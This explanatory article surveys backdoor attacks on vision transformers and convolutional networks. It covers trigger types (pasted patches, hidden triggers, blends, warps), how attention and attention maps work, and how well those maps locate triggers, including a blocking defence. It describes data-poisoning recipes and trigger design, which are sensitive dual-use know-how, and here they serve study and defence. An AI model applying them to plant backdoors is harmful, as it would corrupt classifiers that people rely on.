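# Attention on trigger patches in backdoored vision transformers

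## What is a backdoored vision transformer, and what would it mean for attention to concentrate on a trigger?

A backdoored image classifier labels ordinary pictures correctly but gives a label chosen by an attacker whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears. A vision transformer is an image classifier that cuts a picture into square patches and combines information from them through attention, a mechanism that gives each patch a numerical weight. Anyone who has the model can read these weights. Several research groups have examined them in backdoored vision transformers and report that, on images with a trigger, the weights are often concentrated on the patch containing the trigger. An attacker can therefore design triggers that draw more attention, and a defender might find a trigger by checking which patches get the most attention.

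### How a backdoor gets into a model

The standard example is a stop sign. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who hires an outside company to train a model or downloads one that somebody else has trained. As the attacker, they took a training set of US traffic signs and added copies of stop signs with a picture of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower pasted on, each about the size of a Post-it note. They labelled these *poisoned* images as speed-limit signs, so "speed limit" is the *target label*.

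The networks that came out of this training took more than 90% of the stop signs with a sticker for speed-limit signs. On clean images their average accuracy was between 87.1% and 90.2%, depending on the sticker, against 90.0% for a network trained honestly. So a user who tests the network on held-out photographs sees roughly normal accuracy, because none of those photographs carries the sticker. (Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network called it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.)

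Their networks were convolutional, an older design than the transformer, but the same recipe works on vision transformers. Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*, used ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They picked a source class and a target class, for instance mountain bikes and iPods, and made 600 poisoned images, which is 0.05% of the collection. They then trained only the last layer, the classification head, and left the rest of the network (the encoder, where all the attention takes place) unchanged. Averaged over ten pairs of classes, poisoning lowered the accuracy of ViT-Base, a mid-sized vision transformer, from 79.05% to 78.79%, and the poisoned model gave the target label to 69.6% of the source-class images with a trigger pasted on.

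That last figure is the attack success rate, or ASR, which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, define as the percentage of triggered images that the model classifies as the target label. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, in *You Are Catching My Attention*, pasted a white square on images from every class except the target, poisoned 10% of their training data, and got an ASR of 96.29% on DeiT-T, a small vision transformer. We can't tell from the gap between 69.6% and 96.29% which transformer is easier to attack, because they poisoned a share 200 times as large as Subramanya and colleagues did and fine-tuned a different model in a different way.

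### Kinds of trigger

The pasted patch of *BadNets* is the simplest trigger. The attacker replaces only the pixels in one region with a fixed pattern. This attack is vulnerable to inspection because a person who looks through the training data can see both the pattern and the wrong labels.

Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks (HTBA) keep the trigger out of the training data. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, start from a correctly labelled image of the target class and change each pixel value by less than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. They choose the changes so that the network's internal features for the image come close to its features for a source image with the trigger pasted on. The victim sees a normal picture with the right label. At test time the attacker pastes the trigger visibly onto an image. In the main experiments it is a coloured square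 of 30 by 30 pixels on an image of 224 by 224, or about 1.8% of the area. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, describe the method as ineffective against networks trained from scratch, so it mainly threatens people who fine-tune an existing model.

A blended trigger covers the whole image faintly. Chen and colleagues mix a pattern *k*, such as a picture of Hello Kitty, into an image *x* as α·*k* + (1 − α)·*x*, where α is the blend ratio. A small α makes the pattern hard to notice in the training data. They found that the attack success rate (ASR) rises with α, so an attacker can use a larger α at test time.

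*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the image slightly instead of adding a pattern. The method draws random shifts for a coarse grid of points, interpolates them into a shift for every pixel, and applies the same warp to every triggered image. People asked to separate altered images from clean ones got 28% of the images wrong for WaNet and at most 7.7% wrong for four older kinds of trigger, including pasted patches and blending.

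Whether it makes sense to measure attention on a trigger depends mostly on whether the trigger has a location. A pasted patch has one, as does the HTBA square once the attacker reveals it, so one can check whether attention lands there. A blend or a warp changes practically every patch of the image, so "attention on the trigger" means little. One can still measure whether such a trigger changes the pattern of attention, but that is a different measurement.

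### Patches, tokens and heads

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, adapting a design that had worked for text. It processes a sequence of image patches, where a text transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which are roughly words. Cutting a 224 by 224 pixel image into 16 by 16 pixel squares gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches.

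To turn each patch into a token, the model flattens it into a list of 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels in three colours), multiplies it by a learned matrix, and adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. The model then adds a *class token*, which corresponds to no part of the image, to the front of the sequence. All 197 tokens pass through the encoder, which has 12 layers in ViT-Base. The classification head predicts the label from the final state of the class token alone, so a patch can affect the label only if its information reaches the class token in the encoder.

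Each layer has an attention step, the only step in which tokens take in information from one another, followed by a small network that works on every token separately. Several units called heads (12 per layer in ViT-Base) carry out the attention step in parallel. Each head has its own learned matrices and so its own attention weights.

Within a head, the model multiplies every token's state by three matrices and gets three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Suppose the class token is gathering information. The model takes the dot product of its query with the key of each token, which gives a score that is large when the two vectors point the same way. The scores decide how much the class token takes from each token, and the values are what it takes. With all queries, keys and values stacked into matrices *Q*, *K* and *V*, the attention weights are

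$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

and the output of the head is *A* times *V*. Here *d* is the length of a key, 64 in ViT-Base, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing just because the vectors are long. The softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and then divides by the total, so that the weights in each row of *A* are positive and add up to 1. Row *i* holds the shares that token *i* gives to every token, itself included.

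The model then joins the outputs of the 12 heads, passes them through one more matrix, and adds the result to the token's existing vector. When looking at a picture of attention, it is easy to forget that a weight is only a patch's share in a head's weighted average of value vectors, so a patch with a large weight and a tiny value vector contributes very little. It is also easy to forget that the trigger's content can reach the class token indirectly, through another patch that attends to the trigger in an early layer and that the class token attends to in a later one.

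ViT-Base produces 144 attention matrices for one image (12 layers of 12 heads), each 197 by 197, or about 5.6 million attention weights in total. Anyone who shows "the attention map" of an image has picked some of these weights and combined them, by averaging or by a method such as attention rollout, which multiplies matrices across layers.

### How much attention is a lot?

If the class token spread its attention evenly over the 196 patches, each would get about 0.5%, so a patch that gets 40% receives about 78 times its even share. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, that patch would need a score only about 4.9 higher than the others if the other 195 all had the same score.

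The even share is the wrong baseline because trained vision transformers don't spread their attention evenly, even over clean photographs. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that their models attended to the image regions that matter for the class, and *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes different heads attending to different regions of a clean image. A patch over a dog's face might well draw many times 0.5% of the attention without any attack.

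A fairer comparison keeps the photograph and the patch the same and changes only the trigger. A rise from 2% to 40% would mean the trigger increased the patch's attention twentyfold, while a rise from 30% to 40% would mean it had rather little effect. Yuan and colleagues seem to have chosen their trigger's position with this in mind. By default they put it in the top-left patch, because that patch usually doesn't have the highest attention in the original image, so a rise there would stand out. Even a clear rise doesn't show that the backdoor is responsible, since a bright square might draw attention in a clean model too. Testing this requires showing the same triggered image to a model without the backdoor.

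The number of patches a trigger touches depends on its position on the grid. A square of 16 by 16 pixels in the corner of the image fills exactly one patch, which makes it a *patch-aligned* trigger. The same square moved eight pixels right and eight down covers a quarter of each of four patches. An HTBA square of 30 by 30 pixels, placed at random, touches between four and nine patches, most often nine. An even share of attention for nine patches is 4.6%, so a total of 40% on that trigger is about 9 times the even share, compared with 78 times for a trigger that fills one patch.

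Researchers also differ in which attention weights they count. Huang and colleagues take the class token's row of attention weights in each head, drop the weight the token gives to itself, and rescale the rest to add up to 1. Yuan and colleagues score a patch by averaging its attention weights with all the patches of the image. *Attention Hijacking in Trojan Transformers* (2022) describes single heads, calling a head "hijacking" when the trigger token forces attention to itself. Such heads are reportedly very common in backdoored models and rare in clean ones.

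Averages can hide a lot here. Suppose one head out of 12 gives the trigger patch all of its attention and the other 11 spread theirs evenly. The average for the layer is then 8.8%, which on a heatmap could look like nothing special next to a bright object. This may be part of why Yuan and colleagues, who show maps averaged over all layers, see no real change in attention under a blended trigger, whereas Huang and colleagues, who compare head with head, find that such a trigger changes the heads in different ways: some spread their attention over nearly all the patches that carry the pattern, while others narrow in on the few patches where it is most salient. (They also used different models and different attacks, so it's hard to be sure.)

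### Finding the trigger, causing the error, catching the attack

People who write about this effect often conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that attention concentrates on the trigger, that this concentration causes the wrong label, and that a defender can use it.

Whether attention goes to the trigger is a matter of measurement, with the caveats above about baselines and averages.

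It is harder to tell whether the attention *causes* the wrong label, and one result from Yuan and colleagues gives reason for doubt. When their white square was aligned to the patch grid, the ASR on DeiT-T was 96.29%, and the attention maps highlighted the square. When the square was shifted so that it no longer filled a patch, the maps showed no visible concentration on it, but the ASR was still 91.07%. If the maps are right, the backdoor usually worked without any visible concentration of attention. However, the maps cover only example images, and they are averages, so a few heads could still have been attending to the shifted square. Settling the question requires changing the attention itself and checking whether the label changes.

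A defender does not need to answer the causal question. Attention that is only a side effect of the trigger can still reveal it, as long as it does so reliably. But the defender does need to know roughly how attention behaves on clean images, because every heatmap has a brightest spot, whether or not the image contains a trigger. For *localization*, finding where the trigger is, the brightest spot may be enough if the image contains one. *Detection*, deciding whether an image contains a trigger, also requires a threshold. Huang and colleagues set theirs using a small set of images they presume to be clean, and flag an image when the model's attention heads agree too closely with one another or differ too much in how narrowly they focus.

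## How do attention maps turn attention weights into a picture?

Drawing a heatmap requires reducing the millions of attention weights for an image to 196 numbers, one for each patch. Several methods do this, and they can differ in which patch comes out brightest. They all end in much the same way, by arranging the numbers in the 14 by 14 grid of patches, stretching the grid to the size of the photograph, and laying it on top as colour.

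### The class token's attention in one layer

The simplest map is one row of one attention matrix. Pick a layer *l* and a head *h*, take the row that belongs to the class token *C*, and leave out the weight that the class token gives itself. The brightness of patch *j* is then

$$m_j = A^{(l,h)}_{C,j}$$

People usually pick the last layer, because it comes just before the classification head, and they often average the heads.

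This map is easy to misread because the tokens in ViT-Base have already exchanged information 11 times by the last layer. A bright spot on a patch of grass means the class token took a lot from the grass *token*, which by then may hold plenty of information about the dog next to it.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tested whether attention shows which words matter in a small six-layer text transformer trained to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn, recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and compared that change with the class token's attention to the word. Over 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last. So last-layer attention in that model was a poor guide to which words affected its prediction.

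### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema's remedy, attention rollout, traces information back through every layer. They first average the heads of layer *l* into a single matrix *W*. Then they account for the *skip connection*, the addition of the attention output to a token's existing vector, which lets the token keep its own information. If *V* stands for the states of all the tokens, and we ignore everything in the layer except attention, then

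$$V_{l+1} = V_l + W^{(l)}V_l = (W^{(l)} + I)\,V_l$$

where *I* is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Every row of *W* + *I* adds up to 2, so they halve it to turn the entries back into shares, and multiply the results for all *L* layers:

$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}W^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)}\hat{A}^{(L-1)}\cdots\hat{A}^{(1)}$$

The map is the class token's row of *R* without its first entry. Each entry in the map is the total weight of all the paths by which information could travel from one patch to the class token, where a path's weight is the product of the shares along it.

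A model with two layers, a class token C and two patches A and B is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the attention weights in layer 1, with rows and columns in the order C, A, B, are

$$W^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.2 & 0.8 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and that C's row in layer 2 is (0, 0.8, 0.2). The last-layer map makes A four times as bright as B.

For rollout, we average each matrix with the identity. In layer 1 the rows become (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) for C, (0, 0.6, 0.4) for A and (0, 0, 1) for B, and C's row in layer 2 becomes (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). Multiplying gives

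$$0.5\,(0.5,\ 0.25,\ 0.25) + 0.4\,(0,\ 0.6,\ 0.4) + 0.1\,(0,\ 0,\ 1) = (0.25,\ 0.365,\ 0.385)$$

Now B is slightly brighter than A. In layer 1, 80% of A's attention went to B, so much of what C later took from A had come from B. That path through A contributes 0.16 of B's 0.385. Another 0.125 is what C picked up from B in layer 1 and kept, and the remaining 0.1 is what C took directly from B in layer 2. If B held a trigger, the last-layer map would highlight its neighbour A instead.

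The ranking depends on rollout's assumption that the skip connection carries half of the information in every layer and for every token. If it carried three quarters, C's row would be about (0.563, 0.254, 0.184), and A would be ahead again. In a real network, the vector that a token keeps may be much longer or shorter than the vector that attention adds to it, and the proportion can differ from layer to layer and from token to token.

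In the six-layer text model, rollout had a correlation of 0.71 with the blanking scores at the last layer, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. Abnar and Zuidema also tested DistilBERT, a larger text model, on movie-review sentiment. There they compared the maps with the gradients of the input instead, and the correlations were 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention, so neither was of much use. They warn that rollout makes many simplifying assumptions. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) likewise treats a rollout matrix as a description of how attention passes information along, not of how the model's internal states change.

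### Making the map depend on a class

Both of these maps give the same picture of an image whatever class we ask about, which limits their use for studying backdoors. Suppose a model labels an image of a mountain bike with a trigger on it as "iPod". Neither map can show which patches support "iPod" and which support "mountain bike".

Plain rollout doesn't show whether the network used the places it attended to, according to the description of *vit-explain*, a public code repository, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms. The best-known version of gradient-weighted rollout comes from this repository, and it tries to address the problem by multiplying each attention weight by its gradient for one class, *c*. The gradient is the rate at which the score of class *c* would change if that one weight grew a little, so it is positive where more attention would raise the score and negative where more would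 lower it.

In layer 2 of the small example, the class token's row has 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B. If the gradients for "iPod" are 2 for A and −1 for B, multiplying them by the attention weights gives 1.6 and −0.2. If the gradients for "mountain bike" are −1 for A and 3 for B, the products are −0.8 and 0.6. With negative values set to zero, the "iPod" map shows only A and the "mountain bike" map shows only B, though both use the same attention weights.

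Copies of the code in a forum post, *Suggestions of memory efficiency*, and in a software library, Orobix's *vit_explainability*, agree on how the calculation goes:

1. Run the image through the model and save the attention matrices. Then work backwards from the score of class *c* and save the gradient of every attention weight.
2. In each layer, multiply weights by gradients, average over the heads, and set negative results to zero:

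$$G^{(l)} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h} A^{(l,h)} \odot \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A^{(l,h)}}\right)$$

3. Set the lowest entries of the whole matrix to zero. The fraction to drop is a setting, 0.9 by default in Orobix's copy, which for ViT-Base leaves 3,881 of 38,809 entries.
4. Add the identity matrix, halve, and divide by row sums.
5. Multiply across layers, take the class token's row, and divide it by its largest value.

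(Here *H* is the number of heads, *y* with subscript *c* is the score of the class, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.)

Because the averaging comes before the zeroing, a head that supports the class through some patch can cancel out a head that opposes it through the same patch. The last division sets the brightest patch to exactly 1 in every map, so that patch looks equally bright whether it contributes far more than the others or only slightly more. In step 4, the code unexpectedly divides each *column* by the sum of the row with the same number, because of how the arrays line up. This changes the gradient-weighted map, but not plain rollout with all entries kept, because every row sum is then 1.

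Orobix's copy seems to have a more serious problem. The code saves attention matrices during the forward pass, from the first layer to the last, and gradients during the backward pass, from the last layer to the first. It then pairs the two lists in the order they were saved. With all 12 layers of ViT-Base, this multiplies layer 1's attention by layer 12's gradients, layer 2's attention by layer 11's gradients, and so on, so no layer gets its own gradients. The forum copy does the same.

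This could matter for the backdoor experiments. Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) made the transformer heatmaps in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* with an open-source implementation of gradient-weighted rollout, which they call GradRollout, and computed them for the class the model predicted. If their code had the same ordering, their maps combined attention from one layer with gradients from another. A bright spot on the trigger would still be informative, because the patches keep their positions in all the matrices, but readers could not treat its brightness as an estimate of how much the trigger's attention supported the label.

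### The relevance method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, go further and replace the attention weight itself with a *relevance* score. Relevance starts as 1 at the output for the chosen class and 0 at all other outputs. The method then passes it backwards, and each layer divides the relevance it receives among its inputs according to what they contributed. For an input *x* with index *j* and a weight *w* from input *j* to output *i*, the rule is

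$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{x_j w_{ji}}{\sum_{j'} x_{j'} w_{j'i}}\, R_i$$

where the sums include only contributions that are zero or positive. If three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2 to an output whose relevance is 1, they receive 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The total stays the same from layer to layer.

Skip connections cause trouble here because they add two vectors that may nearly cancel. If one side is 100 and the other −99, the sum is 1, and dividing a relevance of 1 in proportion gives 100 to one side and −99 to the other. These scores still sum to 1, but they can grow very large as they pass through more layers. Chefer and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that each side's share is proportional to the absolute value of its total, which gives 100/199 and 99/199, or about half each.

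When the relevance reaches an attention matrix, they multiply it by the gradient, keep the positive values, average over heads, and combine the layers much as rollout does:

$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \mathrm{mean}_h\left(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\right)^{+}, \qquad M = \bar{A}^{(1)}\bar{A}^{(2)}\cdots\bar{A}^{(B)}$$

Layer numbering starts at the output, so layer 1 is the last layer of the model. The class token's row of *M* is the map. The calculation has no halving step. In plain rollout, leaving out that step would not change the picture, since it only doubles every entry once per layer.

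Most of the improvement over earlier maps seems to come from the last layer. When Chefer and colleagues used only that layer instead of multiplying across layers, their map still correctly labeled 78.32% of pixels as object or background, compared with 79.70% for the full method.

### Grad-CAM

Convolutional networks have no attention matrices, so researchers comparing them with transformers usually use Grad-CAM to make maps for them. Subramanya and colleagues used it along with a second method, Full-Gradient. A convolutional layer turns an image into a stack of *feature maps*, small grids that each show where a pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each feature map by how much it contributes to the score for the chosen class, then adds the maps up.

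With *F* for the feature maps and *k* for their index, the weight is the average gradient of the class score over the *Z* positions in the grid, and the heatmap is the positive part of the weighted sum:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial F^k_{ij}}, \qquad M = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c F^k\right)$$

Suppose one feature map has a weight of 0.5 and values of 3 on a bike's wheel and 0 on the sky. Another has a weight of −0.25 and values of 0 on the wheel and 4 on the sky. The weighted sum is 1.5 on the wheel and −1 on the sky, and the −1 is then set to 0.

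Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer. In ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, this layer has a 7 by 7 grid for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each cell corresponds to a step of 32 pixels, so the 30-pixel trigger of a Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack is slightly smaller than one cell. A transformer's map has four times as many cells for the same image, which explains some of the difference between a blurred Grad-CAM map and a crisp transformer map.

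Researchers also apply Grad-CAM to vision transformers, but they have to decide what counts as a feature map. They can't use the final patch tokens, because the classification head uses only the class token and the gradients for all the other final tokens are therefore zero. Chefer and colleagues used the class token's attention in the last layer. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues used the patch tokens just before the last layer's attention step. Both groups call the result Grad-CAM, but the two versions performed very differently in the tests below.

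### What the maps leave out

Plain rollout uses only attention weights, and *Explaining Through Transformer Input Sampling* (Englebert, 2023) points out that these weights don't take values into account. Suppose one patch has a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length 4. The first adds a vector of length 0.06 to the head's output and the second adds one of length 0.2, yet the first is 12 times as bright on an attention map.

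Rollout also ignores the feed-forward network that follows attention in each layer, which can amplify or erase the information a token has collected from other tokens. Because attention weights are never negative, evidence against a class looks the same as evidence for it. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) points out more generally that a token can receive high attention without being important for the final class.

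Gradient weighting repairs part of this. Because a head's output *o* for token *i* is a weighted sum of value vectors *v*, the gradient of the class score for one weight is

$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A_{ij}} = \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial o_i}\cdot v_j$$

The formula contains the value vector, and its other factor depends on everything later in the model, including the feed-forward networks. So if the code pairs each layer with its own gradients, the gradient-weighted map accounts for values, though only for small changes in the attention weights. It also distinguishes positive from negative contributions and then discards the negative ones, as does Chefer and colleagues' method. Grad-CAM lets negative contributions offset positive ones at the same position, but it shows nothing where the total is negative.

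Multiplying by the gradient can still make a patch look more important than it is. Attention weights in a row must add up to 1, so attention that leaves one patch must go to others, but each gradient is computed as if its weight could change alone. Suppose a trigger patch has 40% of the class token's attention in one head and a gradient of 3.0, while the other 195 patches share the remaining 60% evenly and each have a gradient of 2.9. The trigger patch would be more than 100 times as bright as any other. But moving all of its attention to the other patches, with the gradients unchanged, would lower the head's contribution to the score only from 2.94 to 2.90.

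### How faithful are the maps?

A map is *faithful* if the patches it ranks highest are the ones on which the model's output really depends. The usual test removes parts of the image in the order of the map. If the map is faithful, accuracy should collapse quickly when the brightest parts go first and hold up well when the darkest parts go first. (Whether attention weights deserve to be called an explanation at all is an older dispute, which bears on whether attention causes the wrong label.)

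Chefer and colleagues ran this test on ViT-Base with ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels and measured the area under the accuracy curve, in percent. They also checked how well each map separated the object from the background in 4,276 images.

| Map | Brightest removed first (lower is better) | Darkest removed first (higher is better) | Pixels correctly assigned |
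|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 23.99 | 45.55 | 67.84% |
| Attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 73.54% |
| Grad-CAM, their adaptation | 34.06 | 41.52 | 64.44% |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 17.03 | 54.16 | 79.70% |

Rollout beats last-layer attention on every measure and comes fairly close to the relevance method in the removal tests. Those results come from the people who invented the relevance method, but a more recent comparison also puts rollout behind methods that use more than attention. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removed the 196 patches of ImageNet photographs one at a time and subtracted the area under the curve for brightest-first removal from the area for darkest-first. Rollout scored 0.269, a relevance method 0.340, and BiCAM, which the paper proposes, 0.382. With photographs from another collection and only two classes to choose from, rollout was much further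 behind, scoring 0.148 against 0.403 for the relevance method and 0.463 for BiCAM.

Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and got worse results for rollout. They checked whether the brightest pixel of each map fell inside a box around the object. On ViT-Base, it did for 64% of images with rollout and 93% with their version of Grad-CAM. The boxes are so large that a random point would fall inside about 61% of the time, so rollout was barely better than chance. But rollout was the most stable method. When they changed the image slightly, their measure of how much the map changed was 0.09 for rollout and 1.94 for Grad-CAM.

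This doesn't quite contradict the earlier table, where rollout did better than Grad-CAM at finding objects. Chefer and colleagues judged whole maps, while Nishankar and colleagues tested only the single brightest pixel, and the two groups built Grad-CAM from different parts of the model. Rollout's weaker result is more relevant to a defender who covers the top-ranked region, because that defense depends on the brightest pixel. Both studies tested how well the maps find objects in clean photographs, and a small, high-contrast trigger might be easier or harder to find.

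The most favourable recent result for rollout comes from factory inspection. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) removed pixels from 594 images in order of importance and tracked the probability of the predicted class. The area under the resulting curve was less than half as large for ViT-Tiny with rollout as for either family of convolutional networks. But both the model and the map differed in this comparison. The probability might fall faster for a small transformer than for a convolutional network when *any* pixels are removed, which would make its curve drop steeply even with a mediocre map. The paper reports that swapping in Grad-CAM or last-layer attention on the transformer accounts for part of the gap, so the choice of map probably matters too.

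Grad-CAM and other gradient-based maps have a weakness on transformers, which *LibraGrad* traces to imbalances in how gradients flow backwards through the model. In convolutional networks, the parts of an explanation naturally add up to the output being explained, but these imbalances break that property in transformers. They could also affect gradient-weighted rollout, which uses the same gradients.

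Subramanya and colleagues used gradient-weighted rollout for their transformer heatmaps, but neither Chefer and colleagues nor Nishankar and colleagues tested it. Its components have done reasonably well in other combinations, but I would not assume those scores apply to it, given the discarded entries and the possible mismatch of layers. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, describes even plain rollout as empirically motivated and without a theoretical justification. This kind of map needs testing on images where we already know which patch decides the label, such as those from a successful backdoor attack.

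## Do heatmaps find the trigger in transformers and miss it in convolutional networks?

After a successful backdoor attack, a faithful heatmap for the new label should be brightest on the trigger. Subramanya and colleagues tested this in a June 2022 preprint and concluded that heatmaps highlight the trigger in transformers but not in convolutional networks. They repeated the claim with more experiments in the version published in 2024 at WACV, a computer vision conference. Their evidence is fairly strong for transformers, but it is narrower than the claim for convolutional networks because it comes from one kind of attack and from maps made by different methods.

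### The models and the attack

The attack was HTBA, in which the trigger is never visible in the training images. Saha and colleagues, who invented it, made each trigger by enlarging a 4 by 4 grid of random colours into a smooth coloured square. Subramanya and colleagues used squares of 30 by 30 pixels and the same ten random pairs of ImageNet classes, such as lighter and bee, but made the task harder for the attacker. Saha and colleagues had trained classifiers only to tell the two classes of a pair apart, with about 12.5% of the target-class training images poisoned. Subramanya and colleagues kept the set-up of their BadNets test, with 1,000 classes, 0.05% of the training images poisoned, and a frozen encoder.

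ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the attack success rate for one pair is based on 50 images and the average over ten pairs is based on 500.

Three of the models, VGG16, ResNet18 and ResNet50, are ordinary convolutional networks. The other three, ViT-Base, CaiT and PatchConv, use attention. CaiT is a deeper relative of ViT-Base with extra layers at the end that gather information for the class. PatchConv is a convolutional network that uses attention instead of the usual final averaging step. Subramanya and colleagues made the maps for the class each model predicted, using gradient-weighted rollout for the three attention models and Grad-CAM for the ordinary convolutional networks.

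In the example images, the ViT-Base heatmaps sharply highlight the trigger. The brightest region of the ResNet50 heatmaps lies elsewhere, although the attack succeeded on every image shown. In one preprint example, the ResNet50 heatmap also highlights the trigger, but the main object in the photograph is brighter. The WACV examples were chosen at random, according to the paper.

### Covering the brightest region

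A handful of pictures can't show how often a map picks out the trigger. Subramanya and colleagues therefore turned the maps into a defence, blocking, whose results they could count:

1. Classify the image and note the predicted class.
2. Make the heatmap for that class.
3. Smooth the map by combining the values inside a small window, and find the region with the highest response.
4. Paint a black square over that region, of the same size as the trigger.
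5. Classify the altered image and use the new label.

If the square covers the trigger, nothing is left to activate the backdoor, and the model should return to the original label. Otherwise, the attack should usually still work. The fall in ASR therefore indirectly measures how often the brightest region coincides with the trigger. Because the test depends only on where the map is brightest, it is still valid for these particular maps even if the rollout code paired attention weights with gradients from the wrong layers, as copies of the code seem to do.

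Subramanya and colleagues got these results, with all figures in percent:

| Model | ASR before blocking | ASR after blocking | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 55.0 | 49.0 | 71.59 | 58.95 |
| ResNet18 | 41.8 | 42.6 | 66.67 | 55.37 |
| ResNet50 | 34.8 | 37.2 | 73.94 | 63.53 |
| ViT-Base | 61.4 | 16.4 | 79.04 | 76.94 |
| PatchConv | 38.4 | 14.4 | 80.26 | 76.00 |
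| CaiT | 81.6 | 31.0 | 81.72 | 74.20 |

Blocking stopped almost three quarters of the successful attacks on ViT-Base and about 62% of those on PatchConv and CaiT. It stopped 11% of those on VGG16, and the attack success rate on the two ResNets rose slightly.

The results for individual pairs, given in the supplement, are consistent with the averages. The ASR of ViT-Base falls for all ten pairs, by 20 to 78 points. For ResNet50, it falls for two pairs, stays the same for one and rises for seven. Most of these rises are only a few points, or one or two photographs out of 50, so they are probably due to chance.

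The CaiT row is a little less reliable than the others. Before blocking, the preprint reports an ASR of 83.9% and a clean accuracy of 85.30% for CaiT, both higher than in the WACV version, yet the results after blocking are identical in the two. Perhaps the figures before and after blocking come from different versions of the model. The drop in ASR is so large that this hardly affects the conclusion.

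### Did the original label come back?

A lower ASR could also mean that the black square made the model predict a third label. Subramanya and colleagues checked this for the attention models by counting how many triggered images got their original label.

| Model | Original label before blocking | Original label after blocking |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 21.4% | 66.0% |
| PatchConv | 44.8% | 67.0% |
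| CaiT | 5.8% | 56.8% |

For ViT-Base, blocking lowered the share of triggered images given the target label by 45.0 points and raised the share given the original label by 44.6 points, to 66.0%. The share given any other label barely changed, from 17.2% to 17.6%. The same is true of CaiT, and nearly true of PatchConv. When clean source-class images were blocked, ViT-Base got 73.2% right. This is a rough upper limit, because the square sometimes hides part of the object, and the 66.0% is most of the way to it.

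This is better evidence that the square covered the trigger than the fall in ASR is. They report no such figures for the convolutional networks, where there was little to recover.

### What else a black square does

The ASR can change for reasons unrelated to whether the heatmap finds the trigger. Blocking with a small black square lowered clean accuracy by more than 10 points on ResNet50 but only about 2 on ViT-Base. Grad-CAM may be choosing spots that matter more to ResNet50's predictions, or convolutional networks may be more sensitive to a black square anywhere in the image. Placing the square at random would separate these explanations, but the only reported random-placement control is for ViT-Base under WaNet, an attack without a trigger patch.

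The mountain bike and iPod pair shows how this can distort the comparison. Blocking lowered ResNet50's accuracy on clean mountain bike images from 74% to 38% and *raised* the ASR from 42% to 62%. The square probably covered part of the bike and left the trigger visible, so the model had less evidence for the correct label and the same evidence for "iPod".

The ASR can also fall when the trigger has no single location. When Subramanya and colleagues used a blended Hello Kitty trigger, blocking still reduced the ASR of ViT-Base from 86.0% to 65.2%, averaged over five pairs, a fall of about a quarter. The map may have found the part of the pattern that contributed most, but the square can't have hidden more than a small piece of the pattern. A fall like VGG16's 11% is therefore weak evidence that the map found anything. ViT-Base's 73% fall under HTBA is much harder to explain unless the square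 overlapped the trigger.

### How close did the square come to the trigger?

They also measured the overlap directly, as *intersection over union* (IoU), which is the area that the black square and the trigger share, divided by the total area they cover together. IoU ranges from 0, when the squares don't overlap, to 1, when they match exactly. If both are 30 pixels wide and one sits 10 pixels to the right of the other, they share 600 of the 1,200 pixels they cover, so the IoU is 0.5.

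| Model | Average IoU | IoU divided by ASR |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| ResNet18 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| ResNet50 | 0.039 | 0.11 |
| ViT-Base | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| PatchConv | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| CaiT | 0.66 | 0.81 |

The middle column comes from Subramanya and colleagues. Two squares of this size placed at random would have an average IoU of about 0.01, so even ResNet50 did slightly better than chance. Grad-CAM's coarse grid puts the convolutional networks at some disadvantage, but far too little to explain the ResNets' scores. Its cells are 32 pixels wide, and a square always centered in the correct cell would still average an IoU of about 0.4.

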